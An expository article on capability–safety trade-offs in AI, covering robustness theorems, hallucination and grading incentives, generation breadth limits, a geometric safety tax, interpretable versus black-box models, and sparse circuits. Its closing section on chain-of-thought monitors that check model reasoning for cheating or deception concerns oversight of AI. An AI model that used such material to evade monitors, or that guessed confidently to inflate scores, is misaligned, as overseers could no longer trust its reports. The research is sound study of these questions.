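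The example shows that the theorem is compatible with a trade-off between capability and safety, with no trade-off, and with a gain in both. It doesn't show that safety requires no sacrifice of capability in practice, since with other tests the best available rule might well have to sacrifice one for the other. If capability and safety were both average scores over all possible problems, weighted as in the theorem, every method would have the same pair of scores. The frontier would then be a single point, and there would be nothing to trade.

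A simpler argument does bear on the question, and it needs no theorem about learning. A safety requirement narrows the set of models a developer can choose from, and the best model in the narrower set can't be better than the best in the full set. So a requirement can't raise the highest capability possible in principle. But the loss is zero if the most capable model already meets the requirement, and a developer that is still inside the frontier may gain capability while trying to meet it.

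To prove that a particular safeguard involves a trade-off, a researcher must define what the safeguard requires, specify the problems the system will face, and show that no available model does well at both meeting those requirements and solving those problems. Theorems about robustness and false answers take this form, and their conclusions hold only for the definitions and problems they start from.

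## Proofs and arguments about particular trade-offs

The most general argument that safety requires a sacrifice is the one already mentioned: a safety requirement only narrows a developer's choice, so it can't raise the highest capability possible. If *X* is all the systems a developer could build, *S* the ones that meet the requirement, and *f* a measure of capability, then

max *f* over *S* ≤ max *f* over *X*.

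### When a constraint has a cost

Byrnes argued that trade-offs are unavoidable in advanced AI because every plan for making it safe has at least one "dial" that people can turn towards more safety and less capability, or the other way. He gave four examples. A company can test a system for longer, but this takes people and processors away from building the next one. It can require a person to understand and approve each of the AI's plans, which slows the AI down and rules out any plan that nobody can understand. It can withhold money, extra computers or open internet access, all of which would let the AI do more, including more damage if something went wrong. Or it can make the AI follow laws and social norms very strictly, but the AI will then pass up some actions that would have worked well.

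Four examples don't prove that every plan involves a trade-off. A more general argument starts by imagining a plan without one. In such a plan, either further precautions would catch nothing, or everyone would already be certain that the system is safe. In the first case, the developer still has to decide whether to release the system, which is also a trade-off. The second case is possible in principle, but nobody expects that kind of certainty soon. The argument is persuasive but informal, because nobody has defined its terms precisely enough for a proof.

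Byrnes concluded that people should stop rejecting plans merely because they trade safety against capability, and should ask how much each plan gives up. He would reject a plan only if its safe AI could never do some things an unsafe AI could, even with extra time and money, and was also too limited to do safety research at a superhuman level.

A post on LessWrong makes the bolder claim that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent achieves even more of it unsafely. The post offers no proof, only the opinion that one is probably possible under weak assumptions. The claim is plausible because an agent that is free to cause damage has every option a careful agent has, plus others. But there are exceptions. If a safe agent adds up a column of figures correctly, no unsafe agent can do better, and if the goal is to drive passengers home unhurt, a reckless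 driver does worse. The more effective unsafe agent may also be one that nobody knows how to build. One reader replied that nearly all agents may be harmless below some threshold of ability.

An invented example shows when a constraint makes a product less useful. Suppose that after *t* days of testing, a product's usefulness is 100 + 4*t* − 0.1*t*². Early tests find faults that customers would have hit, while later ones mostly delay other work. Usefulness peaks at 140 after 20 days. A law that requires at least 10 days of testing does not affect a well-run company, which would test for 20 days anyway. A law that requires at least 30 days lowers the highest possible usefulness to 130. But a careless company that used to test for 5 days had a usefulness of only 117.5, so the 30-day law improves its product by 12.5 points.

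The general argument also depends on resources staying fixed. If customers pay more for well-tested products and the company spends the extra money on research, its next product may be better than anything it could have built without the law.

Nor does the argument give any idea of how much a constraint costs. For that, researchers need facts about a particular problem.

### Accuracy and robustness

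An attacker can make an image classifier confidently give the wrong answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. A classifier that withstands such changes is called robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, for some kinds of data, a classifier with very high accuracy on ordinary inputs must have low accuracy under attack.

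In their example, a classifier must assign an input to class +1 or class −1. It has one strong clue, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. It also has many weak clues, say 10,000, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for class +1 or −0.03 for class −1. A single weak clue is hardly better than a coin toss, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. The classifier should therefore rely on the weak clues to achieve high accuracy.

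Now suppose an attacker may change every clue by up to 0.06. That is far too little to turn the strong clue from +1 into −1, but it is enough to move the average of each weak clue from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak clues then look exactly as they would for the other class, and a classifier that relies on them is right about 0.1% of the time.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If the strong clue is right with probability *p*, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

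*p*δ / (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier with error rate δ on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. That limit is 19% for a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs, and 76% for one that is right on 96%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time both on ordinary inputs and under attack.

The number 19 comes from the cases where the strong clue disagrees with the weak ones. On ordinary inputs they disagree about 5% of the time, nearly always because the strong clue is wrong. Under attack they disagree 95% of the time, and the strong clue is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations, so if it follows the strong clue in some share of these cases, it gains 19 points of robustness for every point of ordinary accuracy it loses. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the clues themselves.

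Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real pictures are different. They measured the distance between the most similar pictures from different classes in four standard image collections, taking distance to be the largest difference between corresponding pixel values.

| Collection | Usual size of attack | Smallest distance between classes |
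|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. In every collection, the distance between classes is more than twice the size of the attack. A short proof shows that a perfect and robust classifier exists under this condition. If the classes are at least 2*r* apart and the attacker moves a picture by less than *r*, the picture is still closer to its own class than to any other, so a rule that picks the nearest class is always right. The proof does not apply to the example from Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes there overlap.

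A classifier can exist without anyone knowing how to train it. The nearest-class rule requires knowledge of every picture that could belong to each class, and Yang and colleagues only had samples. The networks they trained still showed a large trade-off. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on new pictures and 0% under attack. The most robust method they compared gave 84.5% and 48.6%. That network got about 91% of its training pictures right under attack, so it had learned to resist attacks on familiar pictures much better than on new ones. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the two scores to 84.7% and 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses how much the amount of training data matters.

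The theorem and the reply are compatible. A trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable on some data, but probably not on these four datasets, at least for attacks of the usual size. Achieving both still takes more data, computing and research. As Yang and colleagues point out, real attackers are not limited to small changes in pixels. We can't infer from the paper's measurements how models would handle other kinds of attack.

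### Guessing and admitting ignorance

The most familiar reliability failure in language models is hallucination, in which they state plausible falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading models encourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

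They propose a penalty for wrong answers and a statement of it in the instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points. (The text of the 2025 paper has 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

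Suppose two models are tested on 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly without guessing, and their best guesses on the other 40 would be right a quarter of the time. On those 40, one model answers "I don't know" and the other guesses.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

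The two models have the same knowledge, but under the usual grading the honest one scores 10 points lower and looks less capable. A company that wants to top a leaderboard therefore has a reason to train the other model.

A trade-off remains, because the honest model's users miss ten correct answers. How much this matters depends on how much a wrong answer harms them. With a threshold of 20%, the penalty is only a quarter of a point, and the guessing model scores 62.5 to the honest model's 60. The guessing model might suit someone looking for ideas to check, but not someone looking up a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues point out that stating the threshold removes part of the conflict. No fallible model can be best for every penalty if the penalty is hidden, because its level of caution is then fixed. If the instructions state the penalty, a single model can adjust its caution to match and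 be best for all of them.

This argument is about incentives. The proof shows only which strategy is best for a test-taker, not how much of the hallucination in real models comes from grading. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that the tests do not directly cause hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some errors are to be expected earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The proof turns the text generator into a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. When the classifier mislabels statements, the generator will produce false ones, at roughly twice the classifier's error rate or more.

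Birthdays are a good example, since no pattern connects people to their dates of birth. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theorem leads one to expect false answers on at least 20% of birthday questions. If many of the species in a birdwatcher's notebook appear only once, there are probably many more that she has not seen. Facts that appear once in the training text similarly indicate how many facts it left out, and a model that imitates how people talk about birthdays will supply dates for the missing ones too. The false answers occur even if every statement in the training text is true. Spelling and grammar, by contrast, recur so often that models learn them well. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), draws the same contrast between one-off details and recurring regularities.

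The theorem applies only to models that are well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they give to statements match how often such statements occur in the text. Pretraining tends to make models calibrated, but later training need not keep them so. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates. It looks up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining.

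### Truth and breadth

A program that always replies "I don't know" is never wrong, but it is useless. Several theorems concern how much of the truth a generator can cover without producing falsehoods. In the problem that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan set up in 2024, a generator sees one true statement after another and has to produce new ones. It doesn't know the full set of true statements, which is infinite, but it has a list of candidates for that set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any list of infinite candidate sets, a generator can reach a point after which it produces no false statements. However, their method does this by restricting its output more and more, and it may end up producing only a narrow part of the truth.

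Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this loss is unavoidable for most interesting lists of candidates. They call a generator consistent if it eventually produces only true statements, and say it has breadth if it can eventually produce every true statement it has not yet seen. For these lists, no generator in a wide class has both properties. The class includes every generator that writes one word or word fragment at a time.

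An example with numbers instead of statements shows why. Suppose that either all positive whole numbers are "true", or all numbers up to some *n* are true and only even numbers are true after that. A generator that produces only even numbers will never be wrong, but if all numbers are true, it misses half of them. To have breadth, it must at some point start producing odd numbers it has not seen.

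A hostile teacher can show the generator 1, 2, 3 and so on until it produces odd numbers it hasn't been shown. The teacher then shows only even numbers. The examples would look the same if the odd numbers had run out, so to be consistent the generator must eventually stop producing new odd numbers. Once it stops, the teacher shows the missing odd numbers until the generator starts producing new ones again. If the teacher repeats this forever, every whole number eventually appears, so the true set was all the whole numbers, but the generator never settled on it.

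Kalavasis and colleagues also prove the result for examples drawn at random, without a hostile teacher. For generators whose range of output eventually stops changing, it holds even if the generator is allowed to miss any finite number of true statements. But if the teacher also marks some statements as false, both consistency and breadth become possible for every list of candidates. In the number example, the generator can treat all numbers as true until the teacher marks an odd number as false. Developers already give models this kind of information when people or programs mark the models' answers as wrong, so the theorem is better evidence for the value of such feedback than for a permanent limit on AI.

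A generator can also do well by a weaker standard than full breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, put the true statements in order and ask what share of the first *n* the generator produces as *n* grows. They had earlier proved that one generator can always guarantee a share of one half and still eventually stop making false statements. No guarantee can be higher, because the teacher reveals one statement for each one the generator produces and so can reveal about half of them first. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) asks whether a generator must give up breadth to be valid, and by this averaged measure it does not have to.

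Average coverage can hide gaps, since a generator might cover half of all true statements but almost none about medicine. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also look at coverage within every large region. If statements lie along a line, a single generator can do as well as possible whichever candidate is true. If they lie in two or more dimensions, as they do when a language model represents text by lists of numbers, the generator that is best if one candidate is true may not be best if another is. The designer then has to decide which possible truths matter more.

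Allowing a generator to produce more falsehoods does not always increase its breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection of candidates for which a generator can make only finitely many errors but covers a vanishing share of the truth, and allowing false output at any rate does not improve that coverage. The guarantee of one half holds for collections whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so this collection presumably has too many candidates to number.

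### The angle between safety and capability

The results so far concern accuracy, false statements and breadth. Young tries to derive a frontier for safety itself from the geometric picture described earlier, in which safety and capabilities are directions in the space of a model's internal representations. Safety training moves the model's representation of a text within this space. The move can be no longer than *B*, the budget, because developers usually penalise training that takes a model too far from where it started.

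Let α be the angle between the safety direction and one capability direction. The change in capability, Δ*C*, is how far the move goes in the capability direction, and the change in safety, Δ*S*, is how far it goes in the safety direction. If the move covers Δ*C* in the capability direction, then by Pythagoras's theorem at most √(*B*² − Δ*C*²) is left for movement at right angles to it. Each unit of movement in the capability direction changes safety by cos α. Each unit at right angles, aimed as well as possible, adds sin α. The greatest possible change in safety is therefore

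Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ*C*²).

With a budget of 1 and an angle of 60 degrees, a move that leaves capability unchanged can raise safety by sin 60°, or 0.87, compared with 1.00 if the developer ignored capability. Here are other points on the curve, with the same calculation for an angle of 120 degrees.

| Change in capability | Greatest change in safety at 60° | Greatest change in safety at 120° |
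|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

At 60 degrees, safety and capability partly align, and the safest possible move also raises capability by 0.5. The developer faces a trade-off only if they want more capability than that. At 120 degrees, safety and capability partly conflict, and the safest move lowers capability by 0.5.

Young's tax rate for a single capability is cos² α, which is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate is the same whether safety training would help the capability or harm it. At zero degrees the formula becomes Δ*S* = Δ*C*, so safety and capability rise together, yet Young describes an angle near zero as the hardest case, where any gain in safety brings a nearly equal loss of capability. The equal loss occurs at 180 degrees, where the tax rate is 1, as it is at zero.

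The tax rate τ measures how much safety can still be gained if capability must stay exactly where it is. The greatest possible gain is *B*√(1 − τ), which is 0.87 at both angles. In a separate result, Young allows for a "negative tax", where a gain in capability adds to safety. At 60 degrees, letting capability rise by 0.2 increases the greatest gain in safety from 0.87 to 0.95. This result depends on the sign of cos α, which a developer could not work out from the tax rate alone.

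### How the tax changes with model size

Young divides the tax into two parts. One comes from crowding. A model has to represent more features than its space has dimensions, so unrelated features can't all be at right angles to one another. If *m* capabilities unrelated to safety point in random directions in a space of *d* dimensions, this part of the tax averages *m*/*d*. For 100 such capabilities, it is 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. But if the number of unrelated capabilities grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, this part of the tax doesn't shrink in larger models.

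The other part of the tax comes from real overlap between safety and a capability, and it does not shrink as the model grows. Young's example is persuasive writing, because someone who can model a reader's beliefs and anticipate objections can use the same skill to manipulate. Knowledge of chemistry likewise overlaps with knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. If one such capability has a cosine of 0.2 with the safety direction, it contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the tax. With the 100 unrelated capabilities included, the tax would be about 0.14 in the smaller model and 0.05 in the larger one, and it would never fall much below 0.04.

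This framing is useful for the disagreement over whether larger models will be easier to make safe, because the answer could differ by task. Young expects the tax on arithmetic and translation to shrink as models grow, and the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry to level off. But the tax rate ignores sign, so a tax that levels off could also mean that the capability permanently supports safety.

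Young also concludes that two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, become easier to achieve together when a capability that promotes one and hinders the other is held fixed. This is true only because Young divides each gain by the most that is possible under the constraint. In absolute terms the constraint never helps, since a constraint can't raise a maximum. Suppose the goals are at right angles, and the capability has a cosine of 0.5 with one and −0.5 with the other. Holding the capability fixed reduces the angle between the remaining parts of the goals from 90 to about 71 degrees, but it also makes each part about 13% smaller than the original goal. With a budget of 1, the largest equal gain in both goals is 0.71 with or without the constraint.

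Young leaves testing the theory's predictions to future work, and nobody appears to have published a test. Young notes that some earlier findings fit the theory, such as the success of training methods that keep safety changes at right angles to capabilities, but doesn't count them as evidence because many other theories would fit them too. The central prediction is that researchers could measure the angles before safety training to forecast which tasks' performance will drop most. A fair test should use the cosine rather than its square, because squaring removes the sign, and the task with the highest tax rate could then be the one that improves most.

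Even a successful test would cover only part of the problem. The theory describes small changes to a model and its average behaviour, so it does not apply to attackers who search for the worst case. It also takes the safety direction as given. If researchers choose a direction that represents polite refusals, the formula will correctly describe the trade-off between capability and polite refusals, whether or not those refusals make the model safe.

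## Experiments on interpretability and performance

No one has tested Young's theory yet, but researchers have been comparing understandable models with opaque ones for years. Each comparison holds something fixed and measures how interpretability affects something else. With tables of data, researchers usually fix the dataset and measure the loss of accuracy. In two experiments on language models, OpenAI instead matched the models' performance and measured how much extra computing the more understandable model needed.

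### Rudin's argument about tables of data

A table of data has a row for each case and a column for each variable, such as a loan applicant's age, income and debts. The most accurate methods for such data are often black boxes, whose calculations are too complicated for anyone to follow. Gradient-boosted decision trees, for example, add up the outputs of hundreds of small flow charts, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before. A generalised additive model is much easier to read. It predicts

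*f*(*x*) = *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + … + *g*ₖ(*x*ₖ),

where each *g* is a curve for one variable. A bank can plot the curve for age and see how much being 60 instead of 30 changes an applicant's score.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim mainly concerns tables whose columns mean something to people, unlike the pixels of a photograph. She argues that neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than much simpler models on such tables when the data is well prepared.

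One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole and that requires more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm called CORELS found three rules that predict about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. The three rules may even do better in practice, because they need fewer entries and so leave less room for typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

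Matching COMPAS does not show that a simple model can match the best that machine learning can do, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. It is a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if the owner published it. A competition that the credit-scoring company FICO held in 2018 is better evidence on whether interpretable models perform worse. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts who will default on a loan, and then to explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes.

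Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A test on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit or the analysts' time. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take a lot of expertise and computing to build, but argues that when the stakes are high, using a flawed model is worse than spending that effort.

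Rudin's general explanation involves what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within some small margin of the best. Because data are limited, many very different models can fit them almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, she argues, it probably includes a model that people can understand.

If the best model gets 85% of 1,000 test cases right, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from a model whose true accuracy is 84%. With 100,000 cases, the margin shrinks to about 0.2 points, which is small enough to tell them apart. If "almost equally well" means too close to distinguish with the available data, Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for small datasets. It is also only an argument about what is likely, since a large set of accurate models might not include any readable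 ones. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines the trade-off as arising when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one, and its size as the accuracy a user loses by insisting on an interpretable model.

Even an interpretable model involves a choice between accuracy and brevity. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules,

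and the user chooses λ. At λ = 0.01, a fourth rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Finding the best list is a hard problem in general, although CORELS solved it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

### When a restriction to interpretable models costs accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on the models a learner can choose from. They leave the term undefined and assume only that someone can sort the models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones without looking at the training examples. As with the safety requirements discussed earlier, the best interpretable model can't outperform the best model in the full set.

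But learners rarely find the best model. They pick one that makes few mistakes on the training examples, and it may have fitted some of those examples by luck. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore divide a model's error into two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error.

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. The estimation error is how much worse the learner's chosen model is than the best one. Restricting the set can never lower the approximation error, but it often reduces the estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer models that could fit the training data by chance.

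For example, suppose the best possible black box has an error rate of 5% and the best possible interpretable model 8%. With 400 training examples, a trained black box has an error rate 6 points above the best black box's, while a trained interpretable model is 1 point above the best interpretable model's. Assume these estimation errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, as in the standard guarantees.

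| Training examples | Error of the black box | Error of the interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 + 6 = 11% | 8 + 1 = 9% |
| 1,111 | 5 + 3.6 = 8.6% | 8 + 0.6 = 8.6% |
| 40,000 | 5 + 0.6 = 5.6% | 8 + 0.1 = 8.1% |

Restricting the choice to interpretable models improves accuracy when examples are scarce and lowers it when they are plentiful. If the best models of both types had been equally accurate, the interpretable one would have been more accurate in every row. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether there is a trade-off and still be right about their own data.

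A black box may learn faster than an interpretable model, even though the larger set it is chosen from contains more models that could fit the data by luck. When that set contains a nearly perfect model, the estimation error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples instead of the square root of that number.

A restriction can also increase computing time without reducing accuracy. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if any of three conditions holds, each a combination such as "short credit history and a recent missed payment". No known algorithm can find a good rule of this form in reasonable time when there are many variables, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. However, every such rule is equivalent to a long list of requirements of the form "at least one of these three things is true", and a computer can find a good list quickly. With 20 yes-or-no variables,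 there are up to 64,000 such requirements to choose from. The list can make the same decisions as the three conditions, but few people could understand it. It may also take more examples to learn, since the number that guarantees a good result grows with the cube of the number of variables instead of in proportion to it.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose performance on data where variables act mainly in combination. Suppose patients recover if they take only drug A or only drug B, but not if they take neither or both. In an additive model, the scores for "neither" and "both" must add up to the same total as the scores for "A only" and "B only", so the model can't give high scores to the two groups that recover and low scores to the two that don't. Adding a separate term for the pair of drugs solves the problem, and some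 modern additive models include such terms. But if the outcome depends on three drugs in this way, terms for pairs are not enough, and a model with a term for every combination would no longer be easy to read.

### Recent comparisons on tables

Experiments can show how often real data have this structure. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. The study used 68,500 runs to search for the best settings of each method, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. That conclusion could still hold if a black-box model did slightly better on most datasets.

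*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark with 51 datasets, does show a performance gap. It ranks methods by Elo rating, the system used in chess, so a method gains points by beating others on the same data. With tuned settings and several versions combined, the additive model EBM (Explainable Boosting Machine) scored 1292, while two kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM and CatBoost, scored 1532 and 1489. LightGBM's 240-point lead means it should beat EBM about 80% of the time.

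An Elo rating is based on how often a method wins, not by how much, so it makes a small but regular advantage look large. *TabArena* also reports "improvability", the percentage by which a method's error would fall if it matched the best method on each dataset. The average was 14.4% for EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM. On a dataset where LightGBM had an error of 10%, these averages would put EBM at roughly 10.7%, or seven more mistakes per 1,000 cases. A bank might well accept that in return for a model its staff can check. EBM took about three times as long to train as LightGBM but less time than CatBoost, and it made predictions faster than both.

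The gap has probably grown since then, because the black boxes have improved. The new leaders are foundation models for tables, which are neural networks trained on a huge number of other tables before being used on the user's. In the 2025 results, the best method on each dataset had 7.8% less error on average than a tuned CatBoost. By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the figure was 16.3%. If neither CatBoost nor EBM has improved, the best method now has roughly 22% less error than EBM. Models within a single family of black boxes have also improved quickly. Based on the ratings in *TabAbax* (2026), TabPFN-3.5 should beat the earlier TabPFN-2.6 about 84% of the time.

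Interpretable models can improve, and how far they trail less interpretable ones depends on which model researchers choose. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network that converts its internal signals into features people can describe. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network scored within 0.02 of XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, on six of seven datasets and 0.064 below it on the other. Logistic regression, an older interpretable method, scored more than 0.4 below XGBoost on three of the seven. If researchers had tested only logistic regression, the performance gap on those three datasets would have looked much larger.

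The skill of the people running the comparison also matters. In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both types of model on a total of 430 datasets. The original researchers judged the neural network better on 27% of the datasets and the additive model better on 19%, and gave no clear verdict on 46%. Doohan and colleagues then analysed the reported scores and found no consistent winner. Neural networks tended to do better with more rows and more variables, as theory suggests, but this advantage shrank over the years.

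After allowing for such factors, they found that about three quarters of the remaining variation in one common error measure came from differences between papers. The same type of model tended to do better on both datasets when two came from the same paper, perhaps because the same team had prepared the data and tuned the models. The datasets were also small by current standards, since any with at least 2,800 rows counted as large, and most of the neural networks were simple. The review is therefore good evidence about how models perform on the everyday problems of scientists and engineers, but weaker evidence about what the best black-box models can do.

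The main drawback of some interpretable models is that they take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Some took up to 100 times as long to train as simpler methods, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". One algorithm, which searches for the smallest decision tree that fits well, took about 100 times as long as the standard algorithm, which adds one branch at a time. Its trees were much smaller and slightly less accurate. But even the longest training times were at most five minutes, because the study set that limit for every method.

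### Language models built to be understood

Researchers need a different definition of interpretability for each kind of data that isn't in tables. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture, such as a bird's throat, with typical examples from the training pictures. She reports that they are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they started from. Language models are harder, because text has no named columns and the models can do thousands of different things. What they write depends on billions of weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. In an ordinary, or dense, model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to be involved in many unrelated tasks.

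In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to train less tangled models at OpenAI. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, which effectively cuts those connections. Each network started dense, and they cut more connections as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

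The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that could do it. To remove a neuron, they froze its output at its average value, so it no longer carried information about the code. They removed as much as they could while keeping the error on the task at a fixed level, then counted the remaining connections, with fewer connections meaning a more interpretable model.

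Gao and colleagues compared the sparse model with a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. They were also responsible for the behaviour, since removing only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as equally capable dense models, both in training and in use. By Leike's measure, that is an alignment tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. Better software and training methods could reduce this tax, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

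The sparse models also had a trade-off between capability and interpretability. When the researchers kept a network's size fixed and set more weights to zero, its circuits became simpler but it got worse at predicting code. When they made the network wider and kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, both capability and interpretability improved. A wider network has more neurons, so the same number of connections can go in more places. It can do anything the narrower one could by leaving the extra neurons unconnected. It also has fewer connections per neuron, which makes the connections easier to trace.

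Widening a sparse network moves the frontier between capability and interpretability outward, but this is not a free lunch because the wider network takes more compute to run, even with no more non-zero weights. Ordinary hardware spends as much time multiplying by zero as by any other number. Gao and colleagues have also not yet managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable.

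### A circuit for closing quotation marks

One of the circuits is simple enough to describe in full, and it predicts the closing quotation mark in Python code. A programmer can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. A model that has read an opening double mark and the word "hello" must therefore predict a double mark next. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains to readers outside the field how the model does this.

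At each position in the text, the network keeps a list of numbers that its layers can read and change. An opening single quotation mark puts a signal in one place on the list, and an opening double quotation mark puts a signal in another. Two neurons in the first layer combine these signals. One detects a quotation mark of either kind. The other gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.

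The remaining steps happen in a later layer through attention, which moves information between positions. The network uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quotation mark, skipping over "hello", and copies the second neuron's number to the last position. A positive number makes a double mark the more likely prediction, and a negative number makes a single mark more likely. The circuit has nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, so a researcher could plausibly have found the circuit by tracing them, without knowing the task in advance.

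Another circuit determines whether the model closes one or two square brackets at the end of a list by calculating what share of the preceding text consists of opening brackets. Two opening brackets among 10 items of text give a share of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, which is less than one among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that their explanation of the circuit was right, and that a sparse model can help people understand a dense one.

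Explaining the circuits was also slow. Each of the three took about a day of a researcher's time, even though the team had picked tasks that looked simple. The bracket circuit had far more connections to the rest of the network than the quotation-mark circuit, and large parts of even these small models remain unexplained. If people have to explain the circuits, their time could become a bigger obstacle than computing power.

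Gao and colleagues suggest that developers might not need to use sparse models in their products. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal signals into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type. If this works for larger models, a developer could pay for a sparse model once, perhaps covering only a narrow subject such as deception, and keep the cheaper dense model for its customers. So far they have tried it on only one other task, also a simple one, and the effect there was weaker.

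### The monitorability tax

Researchers can learn what a language model is doing with less effort by reading its written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. A second AI system, called a monitor, can check this text for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests of how much a monitor can detect from this text. In some tests, researchers add a hint to a question and see whether it changes the model's answer. The monitor then has to work out from the reasoning whether the model relied on the hint.

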